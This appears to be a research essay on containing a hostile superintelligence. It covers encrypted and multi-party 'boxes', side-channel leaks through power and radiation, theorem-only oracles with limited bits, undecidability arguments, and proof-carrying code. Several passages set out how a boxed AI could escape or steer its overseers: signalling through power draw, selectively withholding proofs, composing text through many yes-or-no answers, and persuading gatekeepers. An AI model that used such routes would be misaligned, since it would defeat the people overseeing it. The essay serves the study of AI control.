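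The usual definition of security covers only messages that someone chose without knowing the key. If Hal knew the key and could work out what its thoughts look like when encrypted, it might choose thoughts whose encrypted forms make the computer draw power in a particular pattern. The proof would not rule this out. Christiano worried that the machine handling the key would leak traces of it as radiation, and that a powerful enough AI might recover them from detailed sensor data. He suggested doing those calculations on a quantum computer or, for a formal proof, "shredding" the key and using a new cryptographic technique to reveal the final message.

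A simpler precaution is to fix all of Hal's data before a random-number generator produces the key. The mutual information between the data and the key is then zero, so by the data-processing inequality Hal cannot work out the key, however intelligent it is. Hal would lack only the latest news. The designers would also have to keep the public key out of Hal's data, since a reasoner with unlimited time could work out the secret key from it.

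Leaks of this kind have defeated ciphers that were secure in theory. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Telephone noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike whenever an encryption machine ran. The machine used a cipher with perfect secrecy, but anyone who recorded the spikes could read the message.

### Secrecy with and without an assumption

Shannon's yes-or-no cipher, in which a coin toss decides whether to reverse the message, is a one-time pad for a single bit. If m is the message and k is the result of the toss, the encrypted message is c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ stands for XOR. Then

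P(c = 1 | m = 0) = P(k = 1) = 1/2,
P(c = 1 | m = 1) = P(k = 0) = 1/2.

The two probabilities are equal, so the cipher has perfect secrecy without any hardness assumption.

Fully homomorphic encryption does not meet this standard. The public key and the encrypted program together usually fit only one original program, and someone with unlimited time could find it by trying every possible secret key. As with 50 letters of a substitution cipher, only the amount of work needed to break the encryption protects the program. Gentry's scheme is secure if a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions) takes too long to solve.

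Many later schemes rely on a related problem called Learning With Errors, which is to solve a large set of linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. Without the errors, a laptop could solve the equations by ordinary algebra. *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026) explains why nobody has proved that such problems are hard. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. P equals NP if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and in that case all of these hardness assumptions are false.

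Anyone who trusts only logical limits should therefore not trust this box. A fast method for solving Learning With Errors would contradict no known theorem, so an agent bounded only by logic might have one. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of the problem. Smart pointed out in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that fully homomorphic encryption depends on this problem. Cryptographers took the claim seriously enough to spend days working out its consequences, but Chen withdrew it eight days after publishing because other researchers had found an error.

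### AI systems as codebreakers

In 2026, AI systems began to find weaknesses in ciphers that experts had already examined. Most of the published results come from Anthropic and its Claude models. The July results in the table are from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and the November result is from Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

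| Target | What Claude found | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, the smallest version of a proposed signature scheme | Cost of finding the key falls from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ | None on deployed systems, since nobody had deployed HAWK |
| AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds | Attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best before | None, since it needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices, with 13 of its 24 rounds | Key found in under an hour on a desktop computer | None on the full cipher |
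| Structured lattices, which two current encryption standards use (November) | A new attack by quantum computer | None, since it would cost far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations |

HAWK matters most here because its security also rests on a lattice problem, though a different one from Learning With Errors. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its lattice. This took about 60 hours of work and roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from the US standardization process the day after Anthropic announced it. According to PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), another team used a different mathematical method to attack HAWK, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

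The attack on HAWK did not involve trying every key, so the energy needed to count through them all would not have protected against it. It exploited a peculiarity of HAWK and did not affect other lattice schemes.

The November result is more general but much less practical. A panel of cryptographers who saw it before publication found no new attack by ordinary computers, and no quantum improvement against simpler, less structured lattices. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the work lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raises its confidence in unstructured ones. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the panel also concluded that if the standards were scaled up in a certain way, their security against quantum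 computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. That would make longer keys, the usual remedy when an attack improves, less effective.

The fastest schemes for homomorphic encryption mostly use structured lattices. Designers of a box could choose unstructured ones, but the box would run more slowly. It is not yet clear how much the November attack matters for either kind of box.

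Failed attacks by strong AI systems are also evidence that encryption is secure. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist who helped to develop homomorphic encryption, told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that letting the best AI models try to break cryptography is the only thing that would make us trust it more. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, also hopes for real confidence in the problems that survive, unless AI systems undermine all of our hard problems or we live in "Minicrypt". In that hypothetical world, ciphers with a shared secret key work, but public-key encryption and fully homomorphic encryption are impossible.

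If today's AI systems fail to break an encryption scheme, that is only weak evidence that the scheme could contain a far more intelligent one.

However, a broken assumption would not necessarily free Hal. Hal might discover a fast method inside the box, but it could not use it if its data included neither the public key nor its own encrypted code. The more likely danger is that a thief or another AI outside the box could use such a method to decrypt Hal and run it. The designers would also lose their proof and would have to judge whether the computer's heat could carry a signal, as they would with an ordinary machine.

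### Terrisse's search for perfect secrecy

Terrisse (2023) wanted a box that needs no hardness assumption. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes a plan to use Min Liang's encryption scheme, which works only on a quantum computer and seemed to be both fully homomorphic and perfectly secret. Using a quantum computer does not by itself remove the assumption. For example, the quantum scheme in *Rate-1 Quantum Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chardouvelis, Doettling and Malavolta, 2020) still relies on Learning With Errors. Liang's scheme was attractive because it used a quantum version of the one-time pad instead.

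Terrisse put the chance that a superintelligence could find a flaw in the box at about 95 percent, even if someone built it, proved its secrecy and convinced thousands of cryptographers.

People found the first flaw within months. Terrisse reports in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* that it appears in a basic quantum operation that flips one bit if another bit, the control, is 1. If the control is 0, the operation changes nothing, and in Liang's scheme the encrypted data did not change either. Anyone watching could therefore read the control bit by checking whether the encrypted data had changed. More generally, if a program repeats itself every two steps with one input and every three steps with another, the encrypted version repeats in the same way, so an observer can tell which input was used.

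Terrisse's repair changes the key after each operation. It works for the Clifford gates, a family of quantum operations that is not enough to run every program. More generally, Li Yu, Carlos Pérez-Delgado and Joseph Fitzsimons had already proved in 2014 that a quantum scheme of this kind with perfect secrecy needs resources that grow exponentially.

### Splitting the AI among three computers

In 2026 Terrisse proposed running the AI on several computers instead of one. Two groups of cryptographers had found in the 1980s that several computers can run a program together without any of them learning anything about it. This technique, secure multi-party computation, needs no hardness assumption.

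It works by hiding each number on a random straight line. Suppose the secret is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 7, so that only the remainder after division by 7 counts. The designers pick a random slope, say 3, and calculate 5 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3. This gives 1, 4 and 0, one number for each computer. The first computer's number shows that the line passes through 1 at x = 1, but every secret from 0 to 6 fits that fact with exactly one slope, so the secret can't be worked out from this number alone, or even narrowed down. Any two computers together could find the line and the secret.

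Suppose the designers share a second secret, 4, in the same way with a slope of 6, which gives the shares 3, 2 and 1. To add the secrets, each computer adds its own two shares, and the results are 4, 6 and 1. These points lie on the line 2 + 2x, and 2 is the correct sum because 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Multiplication takes more work because the products of the shares lie on a parabola. To turn the parabola back into a line, the three computers have to exchange some numbers, disguised with a random value that none of them knows. With addition and multiplication they can run any program of fixed length.

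Terrisse argues that a dangerous program could not make any of the three computers blow up. If one did, its owner would learn something about the program, but according to the theorem, one computer's shares reveal nothing.

This is right for each computer on its own, but all three affect the same world, and their combined effects can reveal what no single computer's effects do. In a simpler case, two computers share a bit m by a one-time pad. One holds a random bit k, the other holds m ⊕ k, and each draws an extra watt when its bit is 1. Together they draw 0 or 2 extra watts if m is 0, and exactly 1 if m is 1. Neither computer's power use reveals m on its own, but a shared electricity meter does.

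The theorem therefore relies on an assumption about the computers' physical isolation instead of one about mathematics. Because the computers could leak information to each other, Terrisse recommends putting them at least a kilometre apart, in shielded and preferably underground rooms. Researchers have demonstrated hidden channels between computers up to 87.5 metres apart. The proof also assumes that the three operators follow the rules, have private lines to one another and do not pool their shares. With more computers, the designers can choose a scheme that preserves secrecy even if several of the computers leak to each other.

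### The checker

None of these methods makes Hal's answer safe to use. In the comments on his post, Christiano said the weak point was the test for friendliness, which he had assumed would exist, and not the quarantine.

The box is useful for Christiano's original purpose only at a time when people can build a hostile superintelligence and can prove that an AI it made is friendly, but cannot build a friendly AI themselves. Yudkowsky thought this combination very unlikely. The proofs he had in mind would preserve the programmers' good intentions while an AI modified itself, and they would not work on a finished AI from a hostile source.

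The reply was that Hal could be made to supply the proof along with the program. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a computer can do it mechanically. No checker can settle such questions for every program, but this one could reject any program without a valid proof. The difficulty is then defining "friendly" in a formal language.

Anthropic's November papers show the same difficulty on a small scale. Martin reports that the company published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. Lean confirms that the proofs establish the formal statements, but only AI models had compared those statements with the claims in the papers. If a statement about lattices can be hard to get right, a formal definition of friendliness will be much harder.

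The box has a more modest use for which a good checker already exists. Suppose the designers ask Hal for the prime factors of a huge number, in increasing order. The checker multiplies the factors together and tests whether each is prime. Only one answer can pass, so Hal can choose only whether to give it, and that choice conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 different answers would pass, Hal's choice among them could convey ten more bits. A long computer program could carry far more, for instance in the names of its variables.

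One commenter, admitting the obvious dangers, suggested having Hal write a textbook on friendly AI so that people could build one themselves and understand why it worked. Christiano feared giving Hal such a powerful channel, even if several generations of researchers each rewrote the book for the next. A book that could take over its reader's mind could also make that reader write an equally harmful book.

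### The cost

Recent estimates put fully homomorphic encryption at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower than ordinary computing. Christiano imagined that Hal might need a couple of hours, which would become between 83 days and 228 years under encryption. If Hal learns through training, the designers also have to encrypt the training, since otherwise a dangerous AI would already have run without encryption. Special chips might eventually reduce the slowdown to between 10 and 100 times, but even a tenfold increase in the cost of training would deter most companies.

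Sharing the work among three computers looks much faster. Terrisse used it to run the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can in principle carry out any computation. The protected program took about three times as long as the unprotected one. But the demonstration kept all three sets of shares on one machine. Computers a kilometre apart would have to wait at least 3.3 microseconds for a message at each layer of multiplications, and a modern processor completes thousands of steps in that time. They can reduce the delay by preparing some messages in advance and sending many at once. Terrisse did not test a neural network, so how much the method would slow a large AI is unknown.

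Terrisse worried that someone could use a fast encryption method to train a superintelligence on rented computers without the owners or the authorities finding out. Current methods are slow, which makes this harder.

Sceptics also question whether the box addresses an important risk. They expect companies to give AI systems wide access to the world, where they can do a lot of harm without sending signals through the heat of a chip. An AI restricted to questions with checkable answers would have to be much more capable before it changed the world, and less restricted competitors might change it first. For the leaks that do matter, one-way data links and shielded test machines cost far less than encryption. This is a strong argument against running every AI under encryption, but a weaker one against using the box once, for an AI that people already have reason to fear and a question whose answer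 they know how to check.

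## An oracle that reports only whether a theorem is proved

If people ask a boxed AI for the prime factors of a number and check its answer, the AI can choose only whether to help. Another design extends this to all of mathematics. It is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and people learn from it only whether it has proved a theorem they chose in advance.

Yudkowsky, in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, arrives at the design through a dialogue. Alice proposes safer and safer oracles, and Bob finds a flaw in each. She puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, and he says that it could still manipulate the people who read its answers. She promises not to tell it about humans, and he says that it may deduce a great deal from its own code. Her last proposal uses Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows:

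1. People write a statement in the formal language of set theory.
2. The AI searches for a proof.
3. A small program that people trust checks every step of the proof.
4. The program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not, and thermite then destroys it.

Bob agrees that this might work. Nobody reads the proof, so the AI can't use it to send a hidden message. If the checker is sound, it won't accept a false theorem, however intelligent the AI is.

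The design also limits what the AI can learn from the questions it receives. A statement about prime numbers would be just as likely in a universe with different physics, so it contains no information about viruses or computer chips. The AI can still learn something about the people who ask. If they choose from a million equally likely statements, each choice gives it about 20 bits of information about their interests. The AI also keeps everything it learned in training, however narrow the question.

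### Counting the bits

An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit. With k permitted answers, the maximum is log₂ k bits, and n questions allow kⁿ sequences of answers, or n log₂ k bits in total. The timing of an answer can also carry information. An AI that could report at any second within ten minutes would have 600 possible times, which could carry another 9.2 bits. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano prevents this with a filter that accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten.

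A theorem-only oracle can send far fewer bits than a model that writes papers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model. A theorem-only oracle would have answered the same 4,000 questions with at most 4,000 bits, the size of 500 characters of text. If it could prove 372 of the statements, it could choose only which of those proofs to withhold, so it would control just 372 bits, or about 46 characters. One of the published manuscripts is 199 pages long, which at 3,000 characters a page gives it room for nearly five million bits.

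But people can give up this protection by asking too many questions. Christiano describes a standard trick for recovering a whole proof from yes-or-no answers, using a new AI for every question. People ask whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the answer is yes. Then they ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and continue one digit at a time. If each AI does its best, the result is the shortest proof, or the first in alphabetical order if there are several, so no AI influences the text. But if the AIs withhold some answers, they can steer the process toward a different valid proof, and ten million individually harmless bits could add up to a long document that a hostile AI had composed.

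### Answers from a fixed list

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply the same arithmetic to questions about the world. They assume that their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one possible message would get it released. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. For example, it might pick the company on a list whose shares will do best over the next week, and then receive a reward between 0 and 1 based on how that company ranks.

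Like BoMAI in its sealed room, this oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of individually safe answers that are dangerous together. Several oracles could also produce such a combination. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has examined the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend splitting a question only if people can verify each part before asking for the next.

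A theorem-only oracle partly satisfies this condition, because the checker verifies every "proved" immediately. It also avoids the problem of self-fulfilling predictions, because announcing a theorem does not affect whether it is true. In an experiment with 26 fictional companies, Armstrong and O'Rourke set each company's profit at 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of what the oracle predicted. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6 and people heard the prediction.

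The low-bandwidth oracle has a much wider range of uses, since people can ask it about shares, medicines or research projects. But it needs information about the world to answer, and no checker can confirm its answer immediately.

### What an oracle could do by staying silent

"Not proved" can mean that the statement is false, that it is true but has no proof in ZF, that the AI failed to find a proof, or that the AI found one and withheld it. The checker cannot distinguish between these cases.

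An AI could exploit this without getting a false theorem past the checker. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two encryption schemes the AI proves secure. Both can be proved secure, but the AI knows of a weakness in the computers that would run the second. It proves only the second secure, and so decides which scheme the government will use. When Alice suggests asking an oracle which of two policies is better, Bob similarly objects that any answer from a hostile AI could be a way of steering the future.

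If people responded to "not proved" as if they had never asked, withholding one proof could deny them a benefit but not mislead them. An AI that received many questions could still choose which benefits to grant. Christiano wants to remove that choice by motivating the AI to give a proof whenever it can find one. This depends on controlling what the AI wants, which the box was supposed to make unnecessary.

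The AI's ignorance offers some protection here. To favour the second encryption scheme, the AI has to know what computers people use and what they will do with the answer. An AI with no data about our world usually could not tell which proofs to withhold to serve its purposes.

### What people could do with the answers

Bob accepts that Alice's oracle might be safe but calls it useless. When she suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has a proof in ZF, he asks how that would save the world. By this he means protecting it from the dangerous AI systems that Yudkowsky expects other developers to build. Yudkowsky therefore wants a safe system to achieve something "pivotal", large enough to provide that protection. According to Arbital, nobody knows how to do this with reliable reports that theorems specified in advance have proofs.

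Alice answers that the oracle could take mathematics beyond what humans would achieve in two hundred years. Bob replies that his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works on AI alignment, spend most of their time finding the right theorem to prove. He estimates that the oracle would have advanced some fields by decades but his own by only a week or a month. Letting the AI suggest theorems would make it much more useful, but it could then send a lot of information out again.

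People already want a proof of at least one theorem. The encrypted box's security depends on the assumption that Learning With Errors is hard. A proof of a suitable version of that assumption would give people stronger reason to trust the box, and the oracle would only need to report "proved". But the assumption may be false, or even a superintelligence may be unable to prove it. The owners of a more secure box would also still need to find questions whose answers they could safely use.

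### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI systems produced enough new mathematics to test Bob's objection. The first two entries below come from Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and the third from Leech and colleagues. The fourth relies on SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, and the last on Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

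| Result | Outside checks | What an oracle's users would miss |
|---|---|---|
| More pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart than Erdős conjectured (May) | Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument | A new method from number theory |
| The Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps is false (July) | Researchers confirmed it in the proof checker Isabelle within a day | The counterexample itself |
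| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 (October) | An outsider repeated the computer check | The method |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, so a well-known logic problem is easier than experts believed (October) | Two of the hypothesis's originators are among those examining it, but say this does not certify the result | The faster algorithm |
| Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use for three of the four forces, exists mathematically (October) | Five physicists confirmed that the formal statement matches the problem | The reasons why it is true |

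The result on the zeta function loses the least value if people see only "proved", because many theorems that assumed it become unconditional. But Leech and colleagues rate its practical use as "none". It makes some algorithms deterministic, but the randomized versions are already fast. The faster algorithm for the logic problem may also be too slow to use, and it does not settle whether P equals NP. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that the Yang–Mills proof is a very important milestone but unlikely to change how physicists work.

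Independent confirmation of the October release is incomplete. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof in Lean, but four days after publication nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians on how to publish, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed the findings. Liu records that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen within days. He also reports that OSVerify, a checking program from his own team, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

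Some of these problems would not affect a theorem-only oracle. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge, found that the proof's Lean code differs from its written argument. For example, one estimate has stronger conditions in the code than on paper. Hansen nevertheless told the Hindustan Times that the code probably does contain a solution (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). An oracle's users never see a written argument, so one could not mislead them. But they do have to be certain that the formal statement means what they think it means, and mathematicians disputed that about the Navier–Stokes proof as well.

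The Yang–Mills case came closest to Alice's oracle. On 10 November, the five physicists said they were satisfied with a proof that they did not claim to fully understand. They published about a million lines of Lean but not the 1,147-page explanation, so others had good evidence that the theorem was true but little idea why. Mathematicians had already complained about OpenAI's secrecy, which suggests they would place little value on an oracle that never explained anything.

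On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and released as about 17 million lines of Lean. If the proof holds up, Alice has the answer she wanted, but Bob can still ask what use it is. The evidence so far favours Bob, because people have received far more than one bit per theorem from these systems and have not yet done anything decisive with it. However, they have had only a few months, which is a short time to find uses for a theorem.

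### A prover that has read nothing

These results also came from systems that had learned from human writing. The training data of a frontier language model that proves theorems may include text about psychology, computer security and the company that runs it. Restricting such a model to one bit per question would block most of its outward communication, but the model would be well equipped to exploit any remaining gap.

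Provers can work without human text. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP settled an algebra question that had been open since the 1930s. It searched through logical consequences by a fixed method and used no training data.

Later programs learned from problems they had generated. Firoiu, Aygün and colleagues (2021), in *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data*, started with ten sets of axioms from areas such as geometry and group theory. One program drew random inferences from the axioms and kept the last conclusion as a theorem, which was certain to be true because it was derived from the axioms. A neural network then practised proving these theorems and learned which intermediate steps tend to appear in successful proofs. The best trained prover solved 72 percent of 606 human-written theorems it had never seen, compared with 42 percent for an untrained version.

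The agent in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) invented its own conjectures and tried to prove them. As it trained, it also got better at proving simple theorems from a logic textbook and a teaching game about the natural numbers. *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019) describes a prover that never saw a human proof but proved more theorems than one trained on human proofs alone. However, the prover that saw no human proofs could use a library of theorems that people had stated and proved.

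All three experiments tested the programs on known theorems, most of them far easier than the problems of 2026. Firoiu and colleagues found that their network soon solved nearly all the random theorems in most areas and had little left to learn from them. Harder random problems are easy to make, but many interest no one, and nobody has a good formal definition of "interesting". An oracle's users would choose the theorems, so this problem affects only its training. AlphaZero did not have this problem, because every game of Go ends in a win or a loss that the program can learn from.

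Even axioms contain some information about the people who chose them. Firoiu and colleagues kept only axiom sets with at least ten human-written theorems, so their selection contains a few bits about what mathematicians find worth proving. A library of formal proofs contains far more information. Lean's main library, mathlib, took up 22 megabytes (176 million bits) in 2021. Its definitions have English names, and its files list their authors.

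Deleting the names would not make the library anonymous. *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (2020) describes training a program to distinguish human theorems from synthetic ones, so that another program could imitate the human ones. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how mathlib differs from OpenAI's proofs. Proving a repeated step once and reusing it can shorten a proof, and mathlib's proofs achieve 73 percent of the possible reduction in length, compared with 31 percent for OpenAI's. In their mix of logical steps, OpenAI's proofs differed from mathlib 5.8 times as much as a random sample of mathlib differed from the rest of the library, though differences in subject may explain some of this.

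An AI might guess from such patterns that mathlib's authors dislike repetition and expect others to reuse their work. This is a weak clue because many kinds of intelligent author would do the same. Their choice of theorems probably reveals more, because it shows what they already knew and what they cared enough to write down.

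## The halting-problem argument, and proofs about particular systems

The checker in a theorem-only oracle has an easy task because the AI has already written the proof. Deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe is much harder, and logic limits people trying to prove safety as well as the AI. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and his colleagues argue that this limit makes total containment impossible in principle.

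The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no single algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

### A program that does harm only if another program stops

Suppose somebody has written a perfect harm detector, Harm(R, D). It always finishes, and it reports correctly whether program R will harm humans when run on data D. Alfonseca and colleagues test this detector on a program they call HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I and does two things:

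1. It runs T on I.
2. It carries out HarmHumans, an explicit operation that harms people and takes a finite time.

If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the second step and harms nobody. If T stops, people get hurt. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T stops on I.

Anyone with a perfect harm detector could solve the halting problem by running the detector on HaltHarm. The halting problem is unsolvable, so no such detector exists.

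Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program and can perform at least one harmful operation. These assumptions imply that no algorithm can contain such machines in every case. They conclude that the best we can hope for in practice is a small but positive error rate.

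The proof is correct, but it shows less about boxes than the paper's title suggests. It needs the first step of HaltHarm to be harmless, since otherwise the detector's answer would not reveal whether T stops. The paper's justification is that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. The proof therefore assumes perfect isolation, and the danger comes entirely from giving the program access to HarmHumans, which a box is meant to prevent.

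The definition of containment also requires the guard to let every harmless program run, so a guard that stopped all programs would fail the definition even though it would never allow any harm. The theorem rules out a guard that makes no errors of either kind, but not one that stops every harmful program and some harmless ones.

A time limit also changes the problem. If T has to stop after a billion steps, people can find out whether it finishes by running it that long. Christiano's encrypted box has such a limit, and Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose that every AI model should be guaranteed to stop after finitely many steps. A time limit doesn't make prediction easy, because a program may behave differently on each of an enormous number of inputs.

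Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate the difficulty. An n-state busy beaver is a Turing machine with n internal states that starts on a blank tape and writes as many symbols as any such machine can before stopping. No algorithm can recognize busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared in 2021, there were about 40 five-state machines that no one had been able to prove run forever. An online collaboration settled the last of them in 2024, using different methods for different families of machines, and the proof checker Coq confirmed the result. The five-state busy beaver stops after 47,176,870 steps. The general question remains undecidable, but people have answered it for every five-state machine.

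### What a machine computes and how it computes it

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that the core of the argument goes back to a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

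*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which works like HaltHarm. Take a program q that has the property, and build a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, behaves exactly like q. If T never stops, the new program never produces any output. Deciding whether the new program has the property would then reveal whether T stops. (This assumes that a program with no output lacks the property. If it has the property, q should be a program that lacks it.)

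Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that many things people want to know about a machine do not depend on its inputs and outputs alone. He calls any collection of machines a trait. For example, the machines with exactly 50 states form a trait, and anyone can decide whether a machine has it by counting its states.

Fox divides strings of symbols into classified and unclassified. Classified strings contain information that could harm people if others had it. A contained machine never outputs a classified string or leaks one while it works. A machine could write a password on its tape, erase it and then give a harmless answer. Its output would match that of a machine that never wrote the password, but anyone watching the tape could have read it. Containment in this sense depends on how the machine computes, so Rice's theorem does not apply directly.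 Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues have not shown containment to be undecidable.

Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but this does little to show that containment is decidable. He himself proves that some traits depending on how a machine computes are undecidable. HaltHarm can also be adapted to his definition. Suppose a program runs T on I without leaking anything, then outputs a classified string. This program is contained if and only if T never stops. The only way to avoid this result is to count every way of running an arbitrary program as a leak, and then no general-purpose machine would be contained.

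Fox also suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI, persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five role-playing experiments. These experiments are evidence that people can be persuaded, which has no bearing on computability. Fox's definition is more useful, because it shows that a proof about outputs does not cover leaks through memory, heat or timing.

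### Programs built to be proved

An undecidable question can still have provable answers in particular cases. Fox gives the example of a machine that accepts only unclassified strings and immediately returns whatever it receives. It is plainly contained. Here is a program that does slightly more:

```
answer(x, secret):
    y = x * x
    z = secret + 1
    return y + 3
```

If x is 5, the program returns 28 whatever the secret is. We can prove that the secret never affects the output by labeling each value "open" or "secret". The program computes y from x alone, so y is open. It computes z from the secret, so z is secret. The returned value depends only on y and the number 3, so it is open.

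A computer can apply the same labels to much longer programs. It labels a result "secret" if any value used to compute it is secret, and it rejects a program that outputs a secret value or uses one to decide what to do next. Rejecting secret-dependent decisions is necessary because a program that returns 1 for an even secret and 0 for an odd one outputs only constants but still reveals a bit. In a program that passes, changing the secret changes only values labelled "secret", none of which reaches the output, so the program satisfies noninterference. The example is still flawed by Fox's stricter standard because z is in memory, where someone might read it, but deleting the unused line fixes this.

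This checker always finishes without contradicting Rice's theorem, because it also rejects some safe programs. For example, it would reject a program that returns x + secret − secret, although the result is always x. It would also reject a program that runs T on I and then prints the secret, without finding out whether T ever stops. A comment on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* explains that the halting problem rules out only an analyser that correctly classifies every program as secure or insecure. An analyser can still classify some programs as secure and others as insecure for a stated reason, and return the rest to the programmer to improve.

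Programmers avoid the halting problem in ordinary work too. A commenter on *Design, Implement and Verify* describes a program that is supposed to add a and b. It runs another program, T, for up to a steps, then returns a + b if T is still running and a + b − 1 if T has stopped. The program adds correctly for all inputs if and only if T runs forever, so no algorithm can recognize every correct adding program. People can still build working pocket calculators because, as *Design, Implement and Verify* explains, programmers develop a program together with their understanding of why it works, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and asking what it does. Melo and colleagues similarly suggest building AI systems only from a finite set of operations that people have already proved aligned.

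Alfonseca and colleagues consider this reply and reject it. They argue that a superintelligence that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change would have to be able to run any program and take in the state of the world, while verification works only for highly restricted programs. Their objection is strong against proofs about the AI itself, because today's models contain billions of learned numbers that nobody arranged to make proofs easy. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that even a small model is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He adds that conclusions that treat a model's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model.

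That leaves designers with two options. They can replace the learned model with code they can prove things about, or leave the model unverified and verify the software between it and the world.

### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro choose replacement. Their proposal uses proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which each program comes with a formal proof that it will meet a stated specification when run. AI systems would discover the algorithms and write both the code and the proof, but people would not let them write the proof checker. Computer hardware would refuse to run anything without a valid proof.

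They want the same requirement to apply throughout the physical world. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Under the programme, the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each operate only after receiving a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

The proof checker can be very short. One for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python. Finding the proofs is harder, but splitting a proof into parts shortens the search. There are about a trillion candidates for a 40-bit proof, but only about two million to try if it consists of two independent 20-bit parts.

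Tegmark and Omohundro would train a neural network to find a good method and then translate the method into ordinary code, so they do not expect powerful deployed systems to be neural networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which a network had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted a Python program from the network, and his team used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove the program correct for all numbers. Testing could have covered only the numbers somebody tried. But such a proof requires a formal definition of correct behavior, which exists for addition but not for a task like giving good medical advice.

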